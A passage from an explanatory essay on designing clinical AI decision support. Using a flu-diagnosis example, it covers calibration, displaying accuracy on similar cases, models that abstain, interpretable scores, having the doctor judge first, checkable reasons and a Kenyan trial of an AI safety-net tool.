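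But the patients did not clearly do better. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) quotes one of the researchers as saying that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, because treatment so rarely fails in primary care. Anyone testing a flu model on healthy adults would face the same difficulty. A trial in frail hospital patients, who are much more likely to come to harm, could be smaller.

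Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* describes a Swedish trial of breast screening in which AI support helped find more cancers early and reduced the radiologists' workload. But McCradden and colleagues cite reviews in which two-fifths of the AI tools that reached clinical trials failed to beat standard care.

### Probabilities that match what happens

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted thing happens. Among patients given a 70% probability of flu, about 70 in 100 should have it. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, call this property the Achilles heel of predictive analytics. A model can be right most of the time and still be poorly calibrated.

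The invented figures below are for a model trained on winter patients. In both seasons, it gives a 70% probability of flu to three-quarters of the patients who have flu and to one-eighth of those who don't. It gives everyone else a 10% probability.

| | Winter | Summer |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with flu | 280 | 40 |
| Patients given 70% | 300 | 150 |
| Share of these with flu | 70% | 20% |
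| Patients given 10% | 700 | 850 |
| Share of these with flu | 10% | 1% |
| Predictions that are right, counting 70% as "flu" | 84% | 87% |

The model is slightly more accurate in summer, but only 20% of the people it gives a 70% chance of flu actually have it. A doctor who treats anyone whose predicted chance is above 63% would give an antiviral to 30 people with flu and 120 without it. Accuracy is a poor guide here because so few people have flu in summer that a program that never predicted it would be right 96% of the time.

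If only the frequency of flu has changed, the correction is simple:

$$\text{corrected odds} = \text{displayed odds} \times \frac{\text{odds of flu now}}{\text{odds of flu in the training data}}$$

A probability of 70% is odds of 2.33. The odds of flu are 40/960 in summer but were 280/720 in the training data. Multiplying 2.33 by the summer odds and dividing by the training odds gives corrected odds of 0.25, which is a probability of 20%. A hospital laboratory could supply the current flu rate every week. Developers can also build the current rate into the model. Michiels, Thomas and colleagues set out to do this with 4,597 Belgian patients in *Clinical prediction rules combining signs, symptoms and epidemiological context* (2011).

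A new hospital often differs from the one where a model was built in more than how common the disease is. *A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay* describes a model that was almost perfectly calibrated at the hospital where it was developed. At a second hospital it still ranked patients well, but the true odds of a long stay were about five times what it predicted, so a patient given a 20% chance actually had a chance above 50%. Refitting the probabilities to local records can correct this kind of error, as it did for the falls model in *Extending eFall risk prediction to working-age adults*.

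It can't repair everything. In *Comparative screening performance and multicenter validation of novel inflammatory biomarkers*, a model for diabetic foot ulcers had an ideal calibration slope of 1.00 on the patients it was developed on and −0.03 at an outside hospital. A slope near zero means patients with higher predicted risks were no more likely to have ulcers than those with lower ones. *Perioperative risk scores* warns that a model's predicted risks can be wrong for particular subgroups, so a flu model could be well calibrated for the hospital as a whole but badly calibrated for patients over 80.

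### How the model did on similar cases

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of telling people when to rely on a prediction. The researchers recruited 272 American adults from the general public online and asked them to judge whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000 a year, using facts such as age, education and working hours. They chose this task because it needs no expertise. Four groups had help from a model that was right 80% of the time.

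One of these groups also saw how accurate the model had been for similar people. The researchers calculated this by training a second, simpler model on the first model's record of right and wrong answers. The second model sorted people into subgroups, and the display showed the share of correct predictions in the relevant subgroup.

Four of the model's eight errors came with a reassuring signal (high confidence and high accuracy on similar people), and the other four came with a cautionary one. The last two columns give the odds of following a wrong prediction, relative to people who saw only the prediction.

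| What participants saw | Correct decisions | Odds of following errors with a reassuring signal | Odds of following errors with a cautionary signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | | |
| Prediction alone | 79.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction and "80% accurate" | 79.6% | 1.3 (not significant) | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Prediction and the model's confidence | 82.5% | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% | 1.9 | 0.6 |

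Telling people the model's overall accuracy made them follow it more often but did not significantly improve their decisions. People who saw either the model's confidence or its record on similar cases did significantly better than people with no AI, by about one or two decisions in 40.

In the same table, both signals helped people reject errors when the signal was low but made them more likely to accept errors when it was high. When the AI was wrong but confident, people who saw its record on similar cases followed its errors less often than people who saw its confidence, but the difference was not significant, and both groups followed these errors more often than people who saw only the prediction. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), in which some of the same researchers apply the results to physicians, describes the record as especially valuable for such errors, but the original figures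 don't support that.

Doctors may not respond the same way as these participants. Still, the AI's record on similar cases has an advantage over a confidence score, because it comes from counting real outcomes. According to *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), many models, especially deep-learning ones, give confidence scores that don't match their accuracy. The hospital should also display the number of cases behind the record, so that the doctor can see how rough the figure is.

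### Models that decline to answer

A developer can program a model to give no prediction when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose a flu model is right for 850 of 1,000 patients, and the developer withholds its 300 least certain answers. If it is right for 644 of the remaining 700 patients, its accuracy rises from 85% to 92%, although the model is no better. Doctors must diagnose the other 300 unaided, and those are likely to be the harder cases. A company that advertises 92% should therefore say how many patients got no answer, and what kinds of patients they were.

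The sepsis model that Wong and colleagues tested works partly like this. Its developer advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, because early scores vary widely. That is sensible, but between 10% and 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour and had no blood count, so they never got a usable score. Sepsis can kill quickly, and staff who see no alarm may assume the patient doesn't have it.

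The screen should therefore show why a prediction is missing. If the reason is "No temperature recorded", the doctor can add it. If the reason is "Too few patients over 80 in the training data", she knows that entering more facts won't help. Even so, a model that withholds uncertain predictions will still give some wrong ones with high confidence.

### Models a doctor can read

Rudin advises using interpretable models wherever the stakes are high, instead of explaining black boxes. With a points score, the explanation is the calculation itself, so it can't be unfaithful. The doctor can also adjust the score for facts that weren't entered into the model. On the made-up flu score from earlier, a patient with a cough who has just taken paracetamol gets one point. If his doctor thinks the drug has hidden a fever, she can add the two points for fever, which brings him to the three needed to predict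 flu.

Rudin adds that complicated models make clerical mistakes more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about a defendant, and if clerks get 1% of them wrong, most defendants will have at least one error in their calculation.

A model can be easy to understand and still perform poorly. In *Development and validation of clinical prediction models to distinguish influenza*, having both chills and cough was strong evidence of flu in adults, since only 4% of those without flu had both. But 70% of adults with flu didn't have both, so a doctor who relied on this rule alone would miss them.

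People disagree about how much accuracy a hospital gives up by choosing a readable model. Rudin finds that simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well on data such as age, symptoms and laboratory values, and she calls the trade-off a myth for such data. She argues that readable models can end up more accurate, because they help people notice and fix faults in the data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, changing the algorithm altered performance by at most 1%, while understanding the results and reprocessing the data improved it significantly.

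Her position is harder to defend for free text and images. KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) reports a study in *Science* in which a reasoning model from OpenAI diagnosed patients from the emergency records of a Boston hospital. The model outperformed two experienced physicians who had the same information. A points score can't use such records until someone has reduced them to a few checkboxes, which may lose much of the useful detail. The study didn't include an interpretable model, so it doesn't measure that loss.

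Grote takes a middle position. He doubts that very simple models are feasible for much of medicine. He prefers neural networks with some readable parts, such as one for mammograms that imitates how radiologists reason from earlier cases. The doctor can follow some but not all of the reasoning.

If the five inputs to the flu model in the picture are yes-or-no facts, the hospital doesn't need a compromise, because it could print the model's answers for all 32 combinations on a single page.

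### Thinking first

A hospital can ask the doctor to record her own diagnosis before she sees the model's. There is some evidence that a first opinion makes people harder to sway. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people answered reasoning puzzles and then saw an AI's answer. When the answers differed, people who had been least sure of their own switched to the AI's 82% of the time, while those who had been most sure switched 36% of the time. Sticking with a confident first opinion protects a doctor whose confidence is deserved, but it also makes an overconfident doctor harder to correct.

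Committing to a diagnosis first doesn't stop people from following bad advice. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), participants judged possible skin cancers, saw the AI's prediction and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose on every case the AI got right and fell on every case it got wrong. Xu's experiment gave only weak support for asking doctors for their judgment first, and Cabitza found better results when the advice came first.

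AI Consult also has the clinician work first, but in a different way. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a safety net that checks the clinician's own work for mistakes. The clinical officer examines the patient and types her notes without seeing a diagnosis from the program, so she has none to copy. The program interrupts with a red alert only if it finds something serious.

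A doctor can still ignore a good alert. In the Kenyan trial, specialists reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The specialists thought 72% of these decisions were unjustified. The trial didn't test showing the advice earlier, so its timing may not explain why officers didn't follow it. But when AI is used as a safety net, somebody evidently needs to look into why staff dismiss its warnings.

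### Reasons that can be checked

A case in Nairobi is an example of a useful reason. WEMU reports that Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. AI Consult advised her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened with a stethoscope and heard a whoosh, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

GPT-4o's advice led Njeri to an examination that could have gone either way, and the result was a new fact about the child. She didn't need to know how GPT-4o had produced the advice. A reason is worth checking if a wrong diagnosis would probably change the result of the check. Confirming that the 84-year-old man is sneezing doesn't meet this standard, but listening to his chest for signs of pneumonia is much better.

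*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) similarly objects that heat maps and Shapley values don't let a physician verify the prediction. A physician can verify a prediction with annotations like those on the brain scans in the experiment by Gaube and colleagues.

A language model can also cite a guideline or a line in the patient's record. Even random citations can raise trust, so the citation has to lead to the exact passage. Stan and colleagues describe a proposed system that would record the source of each recommendation, though nobody has yet built and evaluated it. They also mention a simple test of a model's written reasoning, in which researchers described the same thyroid scans to language models in words and then in numbers. The models' answers were often inconsistent. A hospital could run the same test for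 flu by entering "temperature 39.5 °C" in one run and "high fever" in the next. If the diagnosis changes, the doctor has good reason to doubt it, however convincing each explanation sounds.

### What the flu patient's doctor should see

For the 84-year-old man, a useful screen would contain:

- his probability of flu, adjusted for how common flu is this week, with the probability of bacterial pneumonia beside it;
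- how often such predictions have been right for patients over 65 at this hospital, with the number of patients and the date of the last check;
- the facts the model used, and the important ones it didn't have, here fever and cough;
- a warning, or no prediction at all, if he is unlike the patients in the validation study;
- one thing to do next, such as taking his temperature, listening to his chest or sending a swab.

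The coloured symptoms could be hidden behind a button for anyone investigating a fault. Most of the list would fit on five lines, which matters on a busy ward. The doctor should write down her own view before opening the list.

A test is the better option when the diagnosis is uncertain, the result will arrive in time and it could change what the doctor does. Figures in *Rapid Point-of-Care Influenza Testing for Patients in German Emergency Rooms* imply that a positive result on one rapid antigen test multiplies the odds of flu by about 16, while a doctor's clinical judgment that the patient has flu multiplies them by about 1.8. A healthy thirty-year-old who will rest at home whatever the result probably doesn't need a swab. In midsummer, when 4% of patients with symptoms have flu, even a positive antigen test would be right only about 40% of the time, so a molecular test would be better.

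The 84-year-old man should have a molecular swab, because either result would nearly settle whether he has flu. His doctor can start the antiviral while she waits, and she should examine him for pneumonia whatever the result.
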